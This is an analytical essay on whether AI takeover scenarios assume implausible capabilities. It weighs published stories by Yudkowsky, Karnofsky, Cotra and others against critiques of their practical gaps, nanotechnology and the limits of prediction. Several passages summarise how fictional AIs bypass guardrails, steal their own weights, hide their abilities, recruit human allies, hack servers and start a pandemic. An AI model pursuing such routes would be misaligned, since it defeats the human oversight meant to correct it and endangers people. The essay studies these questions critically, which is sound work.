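# Do AI takeover scenarios assume implausible capabilities? How to assess what a takeover would require

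## What a takeover is and what a takeover story assumes

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future that people did not intend to give and cannot take back. Philosophers and AI researchers have discussed it as a serious possibility for years, and some have published accounts of how it could happen. Critics say these accounts give the AI whatever abilities the plot requires and largely leave out the laboratories, helpers, electricity and time it would need. Defenders reply that a takeover would require less than critics suppose, that it could happen in many ways, and that people may choose to give AI much of what it would still need. This dispute is about whether an AI could take over, which is a separate question from whether one would try.

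### Takeover and its neighbours

Disempowerment means that nearly all humans permanently lose the power to shape what happens to them. Extinction is one form of it. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, counts humanity as defeated if AI systems kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. If AI systems ran every army, factory and court, and kept everyone fed and housed but ignored their votes, that would be a takeover with no deaths. If an AI system instead released a disease that killed everyone, and its own computers then lost power because no one was left to staff the power stations, humanity would be extinct, and so disempowered, but nothing would rule in its place.

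A catastrophe can also fall short of both. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, treats damage and disempowerment as separate steps in a six-premise argument. His fourth premise is that some AI systems with faulty objectives will seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage. His fifth is that this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity. A reader can accept the fourth and doubt the fifth. For example, AI agents might black out a continent for a month before engineers shut them down. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the research organisation Apollo Research, similarly distinguish "bounded" from "strict" loss of control. Bounded loss of control does great harm, but people can still contain it, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be,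 with extinction as the model case. They leave out human disempowerment because of its uncertain nature, so their scheme doesn't cover a future in which people are well fed but ruled by an AI government.

Carlsmith's sixth premise is that disempowerment would amount to an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He states this separately and does not assume that humans keeping power is always good.

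Another common term in the debate is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. A system could have such a lead without using it. A takeover also doesn't require any single system to have the lead. Carlsmith counts power-seeking in aggregate, so thousands of AI systems, none of them dominant, could together leave people with no say.

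### What the AI can do and what it needs

Suppose a company runs a software agent on one of its computers. The agent can copy itself to another machine and start up there, and training has left it with a tendency to keep itself running when someone schedules it for deletion. But the computer isn't connected to any other, so the agent can't escape deletion by copying itself. It has the capability (what a system is able to do) and the propensity (what it tends to do), but it lacks the affordance (a resource or opening in its surroundings that lets a system act). If someone plugged in a network cable, the same agent would succeed.

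Stix and colleagues call capabilities and propensities "intrinsic" factors and affordances "extrinsic" ones. They also count permissions, the authorisations under which a system may use its affordances, as extrinsic. They focus on extrinsic factors because researchers still understand poorly how capabilities and propensities contribute to loss of control. The distinction also helps readers assess takeover stories. If the AI "gets onto the internet", it may have hacked its way there or used a connection that somebody left open, and these two explanations need different evidence.

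A capability premise is a claim, stated or assumed in a takeover argument, that the AI can do a certain thing at a certain level. The level matters because writing a persuasive letter takes much less skill than talking a general into mutiny. A practical dependency is something a plan needs from outside the AI's own reasoning, such as materials, time, electricity, data or human labour. If a plan requires the AI to persuade a stranger to collect a parcel, the claim that it can persuade her is a capability premise, while the parcel, the stranger and the money to pay her are practical dependencies.

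Carlsmith is unusually explicit about his capability premises. The systems he worries about outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, strategy, engineering and persuasion, though not necessarily at everything. They also make and carry out plans using models of the world that represent reasonably accurately the effects of gaining power over humans. Takeover stories rarely state their premises this clearly, so readers usually have to infer them from the plot.

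### Four stories

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told the shortest of the four stories in *AGI Ruin* (2022). AGI is artificial general intelligence, loosely a system with a wide range of human-level mental abilities. In his story, an AI with internet access orders proteins from commercial firms, then bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know the customer is an AI to mix them. The mixture forms a first microscopic factory, which builds machines that replicate, spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at the same moment.

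Yudkowsky calls this a "lower-bound model", meaning roughly the least that a sufficiently powerful intelligence could manage; it might well find something better. He claims more generally that a system with enough cognitive power and a moderately wide channel for affecting the world would not find it hard to gain overwhelming power that no longer depends on human infrastructure. To support this, he cites analyses of what is physically possible with nanotechnology. He also recalls critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, and who fell quiet after the program AlphaFold 2. Both points are relevant to whether such machines could exist and whether a computer could help design them, but less so to whether an AI could get the design right in a few attempts, which the scenario also requires.

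Karnofsky wrote partly to show that the danger does not depend on abilities far above human ones. He asks readers to grant that, "for some weird reason", AI systems everywhere coordinate to overthrow humanity, and then considers whether they would win. Each system can do what a person working remotely from a computer can do. Their strength is in their numbers. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies for a year. They make money, exploit security holes and recruit human allies through deceit, threats or honest promises of better treatment later. The allies rent buildings and servers that look to the authorities like ordinary human property. From these "AI headquarters" the systems expand until they have enough weapons, robots or control over other people's equipment to overpower everyone else.

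Karnofsky expects companies to do most of the early work themselves by running huge numbers of AI systems for profit. If companies held back, he thinks a single escaped AI could hack a few servers, find some allies and grow from there, with little competition for server space. His argument depends most on the AIs coordinating. He answers the objection that many companies and governments will have AI systems, which might check one another, by saying that only the total strength of AIs against humans matters if the AIs act together. He says little about how they would do so, except that they could open email accounts. Email would let them communicate, but rival companies' systems would also need a reason to take the same side, which is part of the motive he asks readers to grant.

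The third story comes from *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (Cotra, 2022). An invented company, Magma, trains a model called Alex to do everything a human scientist could do at a desk with a computer. Staff reward Alex for results they like across a wide range of tasks, and Alex passes every safety test they can devise. Magma then sets hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to work on chips, robots and AI software. Their research produces more and better copies, which do more research. Magma's staff struggle to follow events, like someone from 1700 watching a speeded-up film of everything that happened up to 2022, and they rely on crude signs such as whether profits are rising. Eventually the copies seize control in what Cotra calls a "possibly violent uprising or coup".

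Cotra says she expects slower progress than in this scenario, and more division of labour between models. She also assumes, rather than argues, that Alex could defeat humanity. This is part of her supposition that Magma races to build the most powerful model it can and doesn't stop short of that point. Her argument is about why ordinary training would give Alex a motive. She doesn't prove that the coup would succeed, but she states at the start that she is assuming Alex is capable of it.

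Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, three chapters of which follow an AI named Sable. Kraus (2025) outlines the plot in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Sable bypasses its guardrails, steals its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), runs a copy that nobody monitors, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. It then improves itself into a superintelligence, which the book uses to mean an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. Sable then invents microscopic self-replicating factories, covers the Earth with power plants and launches probes into space.

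Sable is formidable well before the superintelligence arrives. AI in Context, which made a 40-minute video version of the story, lists the abilities the book gives Sable from the start. It has a lasting memory, reasons in long strings of numbers instead of words, and performs better the more machines it runs on, up to 200,000 processors that share what they learn. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, but withholds the proof to avoid attention. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a note on the book's website, *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, that they chose a slow, comprehensible version and that the story could have leapt straight to superintelligence.

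| Story | Ability assumed | What the AI must be able to do | What its surroundings must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology sketch | Far above human | Design self-replicating machines that work; win over a helper by message | Internet access, firms that make proteins to order, a pair of hands |
| AI headquarters | Human-level, in vast numbers | Skilled remote work, hacking, recruitment, weapons research, coordination on a world scale | Servers safe from shutdown, human allies, factories or robots |
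| Alex | A human scientist's desk work at first, far more collectively | Long-range planning, automated research, good behaviour under test, victory over humanity | A company that deploys it widely and keeps going, plants that carry out its designs |
| Sable | Superhuman in some respects, then superintelligent | Conceal its reasoning, steal its weights, create a pathogen, improve itself | Processors, laboratories within reach, opponents who miss the signs |

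Only Yudkowsky's sketch needs an AI far more intelligent than humans from the first step. Karnofsky's story never needs one, though "human-level" describes a single copy and hardly fits the whole population of copies. Cotra's story and the book's don't need one until later, so evidence against superintelligence would undermine only their later parts. Critics focus on the right-hand column, arguing, as Kraus puts it, that "intelligence is not the same as power".

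### And, or, given

Whether a long list of requirements makes a story improbable depends on a few basic rules of probability. Suppose a woman has a ten o'clock meeting in another town, and to get there on time by rail she needs a punctual train and a waiting taxi. This is a conjunction, which holds only if all its parts hold. If the train is punctual on 80 days in 100 and a taxi is waiting on 50, her chance of arriving on time is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40.

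That answer is wrong if the drivers meet punctual trains and go home when one is late. Say a taxi is there on 60% of punctual days and 10% of late ones, which still averages out at 50%. She needs the conditional probability of a taxi, which is the probability of a taxi given that the train is punctual. That is 0.6, so her chance by rail is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Carlsmith judges his premises in the same way, assuming for each one that the earlier ones hold.

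She could also drive, and the road is clear on half of all days. Rail or road is a disjunction, which holds if at least one of its parts does. She misses the meeting only when both fail. If the two failures are unrelated, that happens with probability 0.52 × 0.5 = 0.26, so she arrives with probability 0.74, although each route alone was close to a coin toss. (Snow that stopped trains and cars together would lower the figure.)

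A single takeover story needs all of its steps to happen, but the claim that some takeover could succeed is true if any one of many stories could work. Yudkowsky's list of dangerous systems gives several such alternatives. One is an AI that can design nanomachinery and has explicit authorisation to build it. Another lacks that authorisation but can design nanomachinery, get online without permission and pay a person to assemble the ingredients, so its extra capabilities make up for the missing permission. A third gets online and builds something smarter than itself on machines it has hacked.

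Yudkowsky and Soares defend the Sable story on the same ground. They write in *Resources for Part II* that the story "isn't a prediction", and that any particular path becomes very unlikely after a few plausible choices. They argue that the outcome can be easier to foresee than the path because many paths lead to it. They add in *Why did you pick this setup?* that ten or a hundred stories would have been more convincing than one, and that their case rests on the book's earlier arguments.

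The reply's arithmetic is correct, but extra routes don't help with a requirement that every route shares. Suppose the traveller's alarm clock rings on only 90 mornings in 100, and without it she goes nowhere. Her chance drops to 0.9 × 0.74, or about 0.67, and no number of extra routes could raise it above 0.9. Similarly, having many routes protects the takeover argument against a flaw in one story. Doubts about microscopic factories, for example, don't affect Karnofsky's story, which doesn't use them. But all four stories need the AI's computers to keep running, with power and repairs, until the AI can provide for them itself.

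## The objection that takeover stories skip the practical steps

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky do not explain who would repair the AI's computers while it still depends on people. James Fodor criticizes omissions of this kind in *A Critique of AI Takeover Scenarios*, an essay he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 31 August 2022. He finds the stories told by Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and Cotra superficial about how a very capable AI would go from running on computers to controlling the world. He thinks they skip too much when they describe the AI speeding up science, building new weapons and getting large numbers of people to do its work. In his view, people who worry about AI have paid more attention to when it will arrive than to whether a takeover could succeed.

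Without its examples, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The writer gives the AI an ability, often by defining the AI as something that has it.
2. To use the ability, the AI needs practical dependencies, such as materials, test results, equipment and willing helpers.
3. The writer doesn't show how the AI would get them.
4. So the writer hasn't established that the takeover is plausible.

The third step is only partly true of the stories Fodor discusses. Karnofsky explains that human allies could rent the servers and acquire the property, and Yudkowsky names the kind of firm that would supply the proteins. But Yudkowsky doesn't explain how the AI would know its design works before testing it.

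### From "not established" to "improbable"

Missing practical steps in a takeover story don't by themselves show that takeover is improbable. Suppose a man says he will cycle from Lisbon to Berlin in August and doesn't mention where he will sleep. He hasn't shown that the trip will work, but no one would infer that he will probably give up, because cyclists usually find a bed and often don't mention it. A listener who predicts failure needs a further reason, perhaps that the man has no money and no tent. Similarly, a critic who calls takeover improbable needs to argue that, whichever way the AI went about it, at least one necessary step would probably fail.

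In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, lists gaps in the argument for existential risk ("x-risk") from AI. She adds that a gap is "not necessarily unfillable" and that she may even expect someone to fill it. She concludes that the risk is a reasonable concern, though she doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

A writer's failure to explain a step can still be evidence that the step is impossible, but the strength of that evidence depends on why the explanation is missing. Suppose a reader thinks it 50% likely that an AI could manage a certain step, such as testing a weapon unnoticed. If the step is impossible, no writer can correctly explain how to do it. If it is possible, suppose the writer of a short essay would still leave out the explanation 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability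 given new evidence, the omission should lower the reader's 50% to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5), or about 44%. Now suppose specialists spend years on the step and would fail to explain it only 10% of the time if it were possible. Their failure should lower the 50% to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%.

The published stories are closer to the short essay. Cotra was writing about motive and openly assumed that her AI could win. A writer who knew how to start a pandemic would also have a good reason not to publish the method. So the omissions alone are only weak evidence that takeover is unlikely.

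Fodor moves between the two conclusions. He says he doesn't find the weapons scenarios very credible, a judgement about probability that depends on his evidence about how long people have taken to develop aircraft, warships and chip factories. Elsewhere he says that the obstacles to controlling people are not necessarily insuperable, and he closes by asking for more detailed research, a request that his list of omissions supports.

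### Stipulated abilities, missing steps and bundled skills

Fodor complains that people often define an AGI as able to manipulate crowds without explaining why that skill should come with general problem-solving ability. Including an ability in a definition is harmless in itself. Carlsmith defines the systems he worries about partly by their skill at tasks that bring power, then asks separately whether anyone will build them. Defining them this way doesn't change the risk, but the argument then depends on whether such systems will exist.

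A takeover story has a problem when its writer gives the AI one level of ability and then relies on a greater one. Grace thinks this happens with "smarter than a human". People get most of their power from what other people have worked out and built, so an AI slightly smarter than any one person needn't be a match for humanity. She compares Alice, a stone-age genius who may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, with Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. She reckons that anyone who expects a single, slightly superhuman AI to outdo such a project is off by a factor of about a hundred thousand. Large companies can also do far more than any individual, and none has taken over the world.

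This objection is strong against stories about one clever machine but weaker against Karnofsky's, in which hundreds of millions of AI copies work together. Grace allows for that case, arguing that what matters is the total amount of AI thinking and how much of it AIs devote to gaining power. She thinks AIs that were together slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over, but AIs as capable as a million modern civilisations probably could.

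A writer can state the AI's abilities exactly and still leave out steps. Grace points out that what brilliant people can achieve today depends on whether others employ them, pay them and listen to them. An AI's owners would probably sell its work and keep the money, so it could work well for years and own nothing. Karnofsky writes that AIs will make money, so he needs to explain how they would keep it. They might steal it or have a human ally hold it for them. Either would work, but each adds a step that a bank or the police might notice.

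Gaps like this also affect the argument about why an AI would seek power. According to a summary of *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over easily. If takeover would not be easy, an AI has a more complicated choice about whether seeking power is worth it.

Takeover stories also tend to give one AI every skill it needs at about the same time. Fodor observes that many intelligent people have very little social skill. An AI might likewise be a superb chemist long before it could run a conspiracy. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, from the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, defends the assumption that these skills arrive together by comparing AI to humans. Evolution never selected our ancestors for astrophysics or category theory (a very abstract branch of mathematics), yet the same kind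 of brain can do both. MIRI accepts that someone could in principle build a narrow system that matched people across a whole science, but expects developers to build general reasoners first. It concedes that an AI with the mental abilities needed for physics might not yet know any physics.

The human example makes it fairly plausible that an AI would develop ability in the various sciences together, but it gives less reason to expect skill at persuasion or secret organisation as well. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who commented on Fodor's essay, argued that future AIs will have read the whole internet and chatted with millions of people, which is a real reason to expect them to learn how people behave. He also suggested that a system unable to generalise to new tasks might not count as AGI, but that only makes the ability part of the definition of AGI.

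Even among purely intellectual tasks, Grace expects uneven results because some leave more room for improvement than others. No AI can beat perfect play at tic-tac-toe, and none is likely to forecast the weather much further ahead than people can. She also imagines a golden age of science in which progress is very fast only in fields where thinking was the main bottleneck, and she doesn't count medicine among them.

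### Predicting the winner without the moves

Defenders of takeover stories have a reply that, if it works, means they don't need to fill in the steps. An amateur playing a chess master can be very confident that she will lose, even though she can't predict his moves. If she could predict them, she would play as well as he does. Perhaps people can likewise foresee that a far more intelligent AI would beat them, even if they can't foresee how.

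The amateur's confidence rests on a lot of evidence. Chess players have Elo ratings, which organisers calculate from past results, and a formula converts the gap between two ratings into the stronger player's expected score. With a win worth 1 and a draw worth a half, a player who is *d* points ahead has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91. Grace puts the gap between the best and worst players at about 2,000 points, which gives 0.99999, so the amateur can predict the winner without knowing the opening moves.

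Kokotajlo strongly disagrees with Fodor's conclusions, but he agreed that the subject had received too little study and said that no science of takeover seemed to exist. He wrote that there is military science, a science of winning elections, and a few books on seizing power in a dictatorship, but he knew of no general study of how agents among other agents accumulate influence and achieve large goals over long periods. Without such a study, or any ratings of skill at takeover, neither defenders nor critics of takeover scenarios can calculate how likely an AI of a given intelligence is to succeed.

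Chess players are also equal in nearly everything except skill. Both start with the same pieces and see the whole board, and neither can switch the other off. In a real conflict with an AI, people would start with the land, the armies, the power stations and the computers on which the AI runs. A master who gives up his queen before the first move may lose to a good club player, so the result depends on the size of the handicap as well as the gap in skill.

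Grace offers everyday evidence that other advantages can outweigh intelligence. By a rough estimate, people with an IQ of 130 earn a modest $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world, and elephants don't rule gnats. These examples count against the idea that the smarter side wins regardless of the other side's advantages. They don't settle much about an AI with a far larger lead in intelligence, though, and Mensa isn't trying to seize power.

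The lack of fixed rules could also help the AI. Unlike a chess program, which can only make moves its opponent knows are possible, an AI acting in the world could exploit a software flaw that no human knew about. But it would have to plan around accidents and people's decisions. Grace describes a possible future in which the world's uncertainties limit AIs to schemes only slightly more complicated than those people can manage.

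MIRI expects a large gap between AI and human abilities. It says that within a year, AI went from being unable to win a match against the weakest professional players of the board game Go to being unbeatable by the best, and it expects AI to overtake human scientists in a similar way. If an AI had a lead like that over all of humanity in a contest for control, even after counting humanity's existing advantages, people could predict that it would win without knowing its moves. But how much of a lead in scientific reasoning would carry over to that contest depends on whether the AI could get materials, money and helpers, so the chess analogy can't replace the missing steps.

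### How much detail a story needs

Writing out the steps creates a different problem, because each added detail makes the story less likely to come true as told, as Yudkowsky and Soares concede about Sable. But if defenders leave the details out, critics call the story vague.

Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, a blog post on AI risk, recommends leaving out elements that sound like science fiction to reach a broader audience. It argues that an AI with fast reactions, a perfect memory for public data and superhuman strategic planning would already pose plenty of risk. This is sensible advice about which capabilities to assume, and it removes the need for nanofactories, but someone or something would still have to carry out the AI's plan.

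The difficulty is less serious if the story is meant to show that takeover is possible, not to forecast it. Suppose a bank hires a security tester, who walks in through the loading bay in a borrowed uniform. Most burglars don't have that uniform, but his route still shows that the bank is vulnerable. The tester does have to get in, though, and a report that he got past the guard "somehow" would teach the manager nothing about the guard.

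A writer can reasonably say "somehow" when the reader can estimate how likely it is. Suppose an AI could raise money only through trading, fraud or gifts, and a reader gives these a 10%, 20% and 5% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is then between 20%, the figure for fraud alone, and 35%, the sum of all three. The writer doesn't need to choose between them. But the reader could work out this range only by considering particular methods. If neither the writer nor the reader can name one, "somehow" has no such support.

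### Optimistic stories skip steps too

For each gap in the argument, Grace sketches how the world might look if that gap mattered. In one sketch, AIs can't own property, vote or get paid. They are very persuasive, but they don't win, mainly because people widely understand that they want power for pointless ends. Grace doesn't explain how people come to understand this, or why no company gives its AI a budget. Her sketches are only illustrations, but takeover stories can be defended on the same grounds.

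Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, make a firmer claim in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They expect AIs to pass through a stage at which they are roughly as hard to control as Microsoft, which no one can simply switch off but which can't conquer the world either. During this stage, they say, people will notice problems and correct them, as they did with cars and aircraft. For that to work, the problems have to become visible while people can still act, and the companies have to correct the causes and not just the symptoms. The essay's evidence is mainly precedents from other technologies and the fact that language models became much better at following instructions between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Those models were too weak to test what happens when an AI can resist correction.

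This means that a prediction of survival needs its own argument, though that argument wouldn't fill any gaps in the takeover stories. MIRI quotes Jack Rabuck, who noticed that Yudkowsky and his interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, disagreed about which outcome was the complicated one. Patel treated human extinction as requiring a series of events, any of which could prevent it by not happening, while Yudkowsky thought survival required such a series and most paths led to extinction.

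MIRI agrees with Yudkowsky but doesn't consider this argument decisive. It notes that NASA's rocket launches usually succeed, although many things have to go right at once. On the other side, Grace says that rapid destruction of the world seems unlikely at first sight, since nothing has ever done it. Neither observation settles which outcome should be the default, because rocket engineers know a great deal about each part of a launch, and the historical record contains no AI with the abilities in question.

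### The charge of unfalsifiability

Barnett and colleagues argue that no observation could count against Yudkowsky and Soares's takeover argument, which is a more serious charge than vagueness. Barnett and colleagues are not neutral, since their critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world. They ask for a theory supported by evidence, but they don't need to see a hostile superintelligence before they will believe in one. They say that a theory which makes no testable predictions about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable".

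Barnett and colleagues aim this criticism mainly at claims about what AIs want. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an AI's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, since its makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same of a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office, since the co-worker might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone. Their reply is about an AI's propensity to be hostile, so even if it is right, it doesn't show that a hostile AI would lose.

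However, a similar charge can apply to arguments about capability. Suppose a critic shows that the microscopic factories wouldn't work, and the defender answers that a cleverer AI would find another plan. If the defender gives that answer for every plan, no failed plan can count against the claim.

Defenders have some reasonable answers. A commenter on the forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues objected to the insistence that only empirical evidence should count. Engineers, for example, reject bridge designs based on calculations, without waiting for a collapse. MIRI adds that with an AI smarter than people, waiting for experimental proof of danger would itself be lethal. Some defenders also say that the charge applies equally to optimists, because if both sides expect the same things until AIs are strong enough to take over, neither can test its view before then.

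These answers show that an untested claim can be reasonable, but they don't justify near-certainty about it. The engineers trust their calculations because people have checked the same theory on thousands of other bridges. In an exchange that MIRI reprints, Aryeh Englander tells Yudkowsky that anyone nearly certain of disaster must also be very sure of having the right model. Yudkowsky replies that someone with a specific theory of why a rocket will explode shouldn't become hopeful just because he is also unsure how rockets work. Englander answers that other people doubt whether the rocket is the right comparison.

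Some of the capability claims can be tested. MIRI says that AI able to do science at a human level would outperform people immediately or very soon afterwards. That claim would be wrong if AI systems matched good scientists across a whole field and then stayed at that level for ten years. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers must solve the control problem while AI is weak, because their solutions have to work on the first try once it is strong. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the line between "before" and "after" is so sharp. Observers can partly check this by watching whether AIs gain the relevant abilities gradually, and whether the control measures for each generation still work on the next. Success with weaker systems would make this more optimistic view more credible, but it wouldn't prove that the same measures would work against an AI able to defeat humanity.

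### What each side would have to show

To show that takeover is possible, a defender must describe at least one complete route, explaining how good the AI must be at each task and why it could obtain each thing it needs from outside. Showing that takeover is likely also requires arguing that the AIs people actually build will have the right abilities and affordances at the same time, and that people won't block the route first. Citing many possible routes helps only if several of them pass the same checks.

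Showing that a writer hasn't made the case for takeover is easier than showing that takeover is improbable. The critic needs to find only one step that the story requires and doesn't support, and Fodor finds several. A critic who argues that takeover is improbable must identify something that every workable route needs, or find separate weaknesses in all of them. The critic must then show that AIs probably couldn't get what they lacked, even if companies and governments gave them some of it in the ordinary course of business. Fodor tries to show this with evidence about how long new technologies take, but the argument works only if greater intelligence couldn't greatly shorten that time.

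## Whether intelligence can replace experiments and factories

In most takeover scenarios, AI systems do research much faster than people can and develop weapons or machines that nobody else has. Critics doubt this step because research involves more than thinking. An AI that thinks very fast still has to wait for cells to grow or a factory to open. How much this slows the AI down depends on how much of the work is waiting.

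### How far faster thinking shortens a project

Developing a new technology takes theory, data, experiments, tooling (making the instruments and machines) and production. More thinking would help with all five, but with some much more than others.

| Part of the work | What far more thinking could do | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Shorten nearly all of it | Simulations too heavy for the available computers |
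| Data | Get more out of existing measurements | Measurements that nobody has made yet |
| Experiment | Choose better trials and learn more from each | The trial itself, and preparing samples for it |
| Tooling | Produce better designs with fewer false starts | Ordering, building and adjusting the parts |
| Production | Plan the factory well and cut waste | Materials, energy and machine time |

Suppose a project takes ten years, six for thinking and four for everything else. If an AI thinks 100 times faster, the six years shrink to about three weeks. The other four years don't change, so the project takes 4.06 years, which is about 2.5 times faster. In general, if thinking takes a fraction *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Here *p* is 0.6, so even infinitely fast thinking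 would make the project only 2.5 times faster. To make it ten times faster, the AI would also have to cut the other four years to about eleven months.

A speed-up of 2.5 could still be dangerous. If the AI and its rivals start from the same point, the AI finishes after four years and the rivals after ten, so for six years only the AI has the technology. If that technology were a weapon nobody could counter, those six years would give the AI a decisive strategic advantage. But the rivals would also have four years to notice the laboratories, and if they had similar AI systems, they would get the same speed-up.

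### What the history of research shows

Fodor argues partly from the history of science that the other four years are hard to shrink. The number of academic articles published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, and the number of researchers and their funding have also grown substantially. Yet he sees no clear acceleration in scientific or economic progress. He concludes that many other things limit research, including the instruments that collect data and the ideas already in circulation. Several people often make the same breakthrough at about the same time, which suggests to him that discoveries come when the groundwork is ready.

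The same record could also mean that scientific problems get harder as the easy ones are solved, just as a mine needs more miners every year to bring up the same tonnage once the easy ore is gone. If so, the extra researchers may be the reason that progress hasn't slowed, and a sudden hundredfold increase in research could speed it up considerably for a while. Article counts are also a poor measure of thought. The record is therefore good evidence that progress doesn't grow in proportion to effort, but weak evidence that a huge increase in effort would achieve little.

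Fodor also cites the F-35 fighter, which took about fifteen years from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford*, which took about ten years to build and fit out. These times reflect the budgets, committees and working hours of human organisations, and nobody knows how much of the F-35's fifteen years was physically necessary. Kokotajlo compares a superintelligence to a speedrunner, someone who finishes a video game far faster than other good players. But speedrunners usually get that fast by playing the same game repeatedly, which is close to Fodor's point that engineers learn by doing.

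Kokotajlo's other evidence is the experience curve, the predictable fall in costs that many industries see as producers gain experience. In a common form of the curve, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. If that percentage is 20, halving the cost takes about 3.1 doublings, or roughly 8.6 times as many units. This is some evidence that progress responds to effort. But much of that effort is production, so the curve doesn't show that thinking could replace it. Someone would still have to build the units, although a cleverer engineer might learn more from each one.

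### The dispute over nanotechnology

Yudkowsky's sketch relies on self-replicating machines that he calls "diamondoid bacteria". In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who simulates matter at the nanoscale, examined how close anyone has come to making them. Yudkowsky coined the phrase, but a small research programme had pursued the idea behind it. Starting in the early 2000s, the Nanofactory Collaboration hoped to build diamond-like structures by placing atoms mechanically, and eventually to build a tiny factory that could copy itself. The group planned to complete three of the project's four stages by 2023.

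The group published about a dozen peer-reviewed articles, all of them theoretical or computational as far as titotal could tell. In one, they simulated a tool for placing two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The better version of the tool failed in four out of five simulated attempts. A later paper claimed that the tool succeeded every time in a more advanced simulation, which titotal found hard to believe. An experiment could have settled the matter, but the only experimental team to join the project never got that far. Its head, the Nottingham physicist Philip Moriarty, told titotal that after ten months they had only a few poor images of the diamond surface. Without good images, they couldn't have told whether the atoms had landed. They switched to silicon, which went much better, and the diamond calculations were of no use for building anything.

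The team was unable to get past the fiddly work of preparing diamond surfaces and repairing the tip of a microscope, a problem that titotal thinks a theorist would easily miss. An AI might have foreseen it, or moved to silicon sooner, but it would have needed a laboratory to find out whether silicon was better. Still, one team's ten months on an underfunded project are weak evidence of what a large and patient effort could do. titotal guesses that such factories are at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they are possible at all. In a comment on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, the copy of the essay on the forum LessWrong, titotal adds that the essay examines one proposed method and isn't meant to debunk AI risk as a whole.

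Kokotajlo replied that the current rate is the wrong measure, and that the question is whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years. His and titotal's published guesses were close on what physics allows. Kokotajlo put a 95% chance on some programmable self-copying factory far more impressive than ordinary life being possible, and titotal put more than 95% on something self-replicating that outdoes bacteria, without knowing by how much. They disagreed about diamond-like material, to which Kokotajlo gave 80% and titotal at most 10%. They also disagreed about time. Kokotajlo gave a million superintelligences around a 50% chance of succeeding within a few years, a number he admitted he had made up, and titotal guessed they would fail.

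titotal expects experiments to be the bottleneck. If the AIs employ people in a laboratory, the work goes at human speed, and if they want an automated laboratory, people have to build it first, which would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo thinks that people could simply act as the AIs' hands, and that an automated laboratory might take a year or two, given "an obedient human nation of servants". He added that he hadn't assumed the AIs would work in secret, which would probably make the project much harder. titotal objected that someone in that nation would warn the rest of the world, and Kokotajlo put off answering.

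By this point they were arguing more about politics than chemistry. AIs that command a nation already have much of the power that nanotechnology was supposed to give them. In Yudkowsky's scenario the AI has an internet connection and one unwitting helper, while Kokotajlo's 50% estimate is for a much better-equipped AI.

### Limits of prediction

An AI could skip experiments if it could predict their results. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that no intelligence could predict a chaotic system for long, because any error in the starting measurements, however small, grows exponentially and eventually makes the forecast useless. Weather simulations, for example, are less accurate than historical averages when forecasting more than about ten days ahead.

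AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* works through a simpler case. Each time the ball hits one of the round disks on the table, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, enough to turn an error the width of an atom into one the width of a disk. Better measurement helps very little. A player who knows the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre can predict three or four bounces, and measuring it a million times more precisely adds fewer than nine more.

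Professional pinball players do well despite the chaos by catching the ball on the flippers and aiming it up ramps, where its path is predictable. Engineers can also avoid or control chaos. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a reply to the argument that chaos would limit a superintelligence, points out that a double pendulum, a standard example of chaos, stays upright if it is vibrated fast enough. The reply also argues that the objection proves too much, since people have built a civilisation in the same chaotic world. Chaos would protect humanity only if people had already found nearly all the useful regularities, and nobody has shown that they have.

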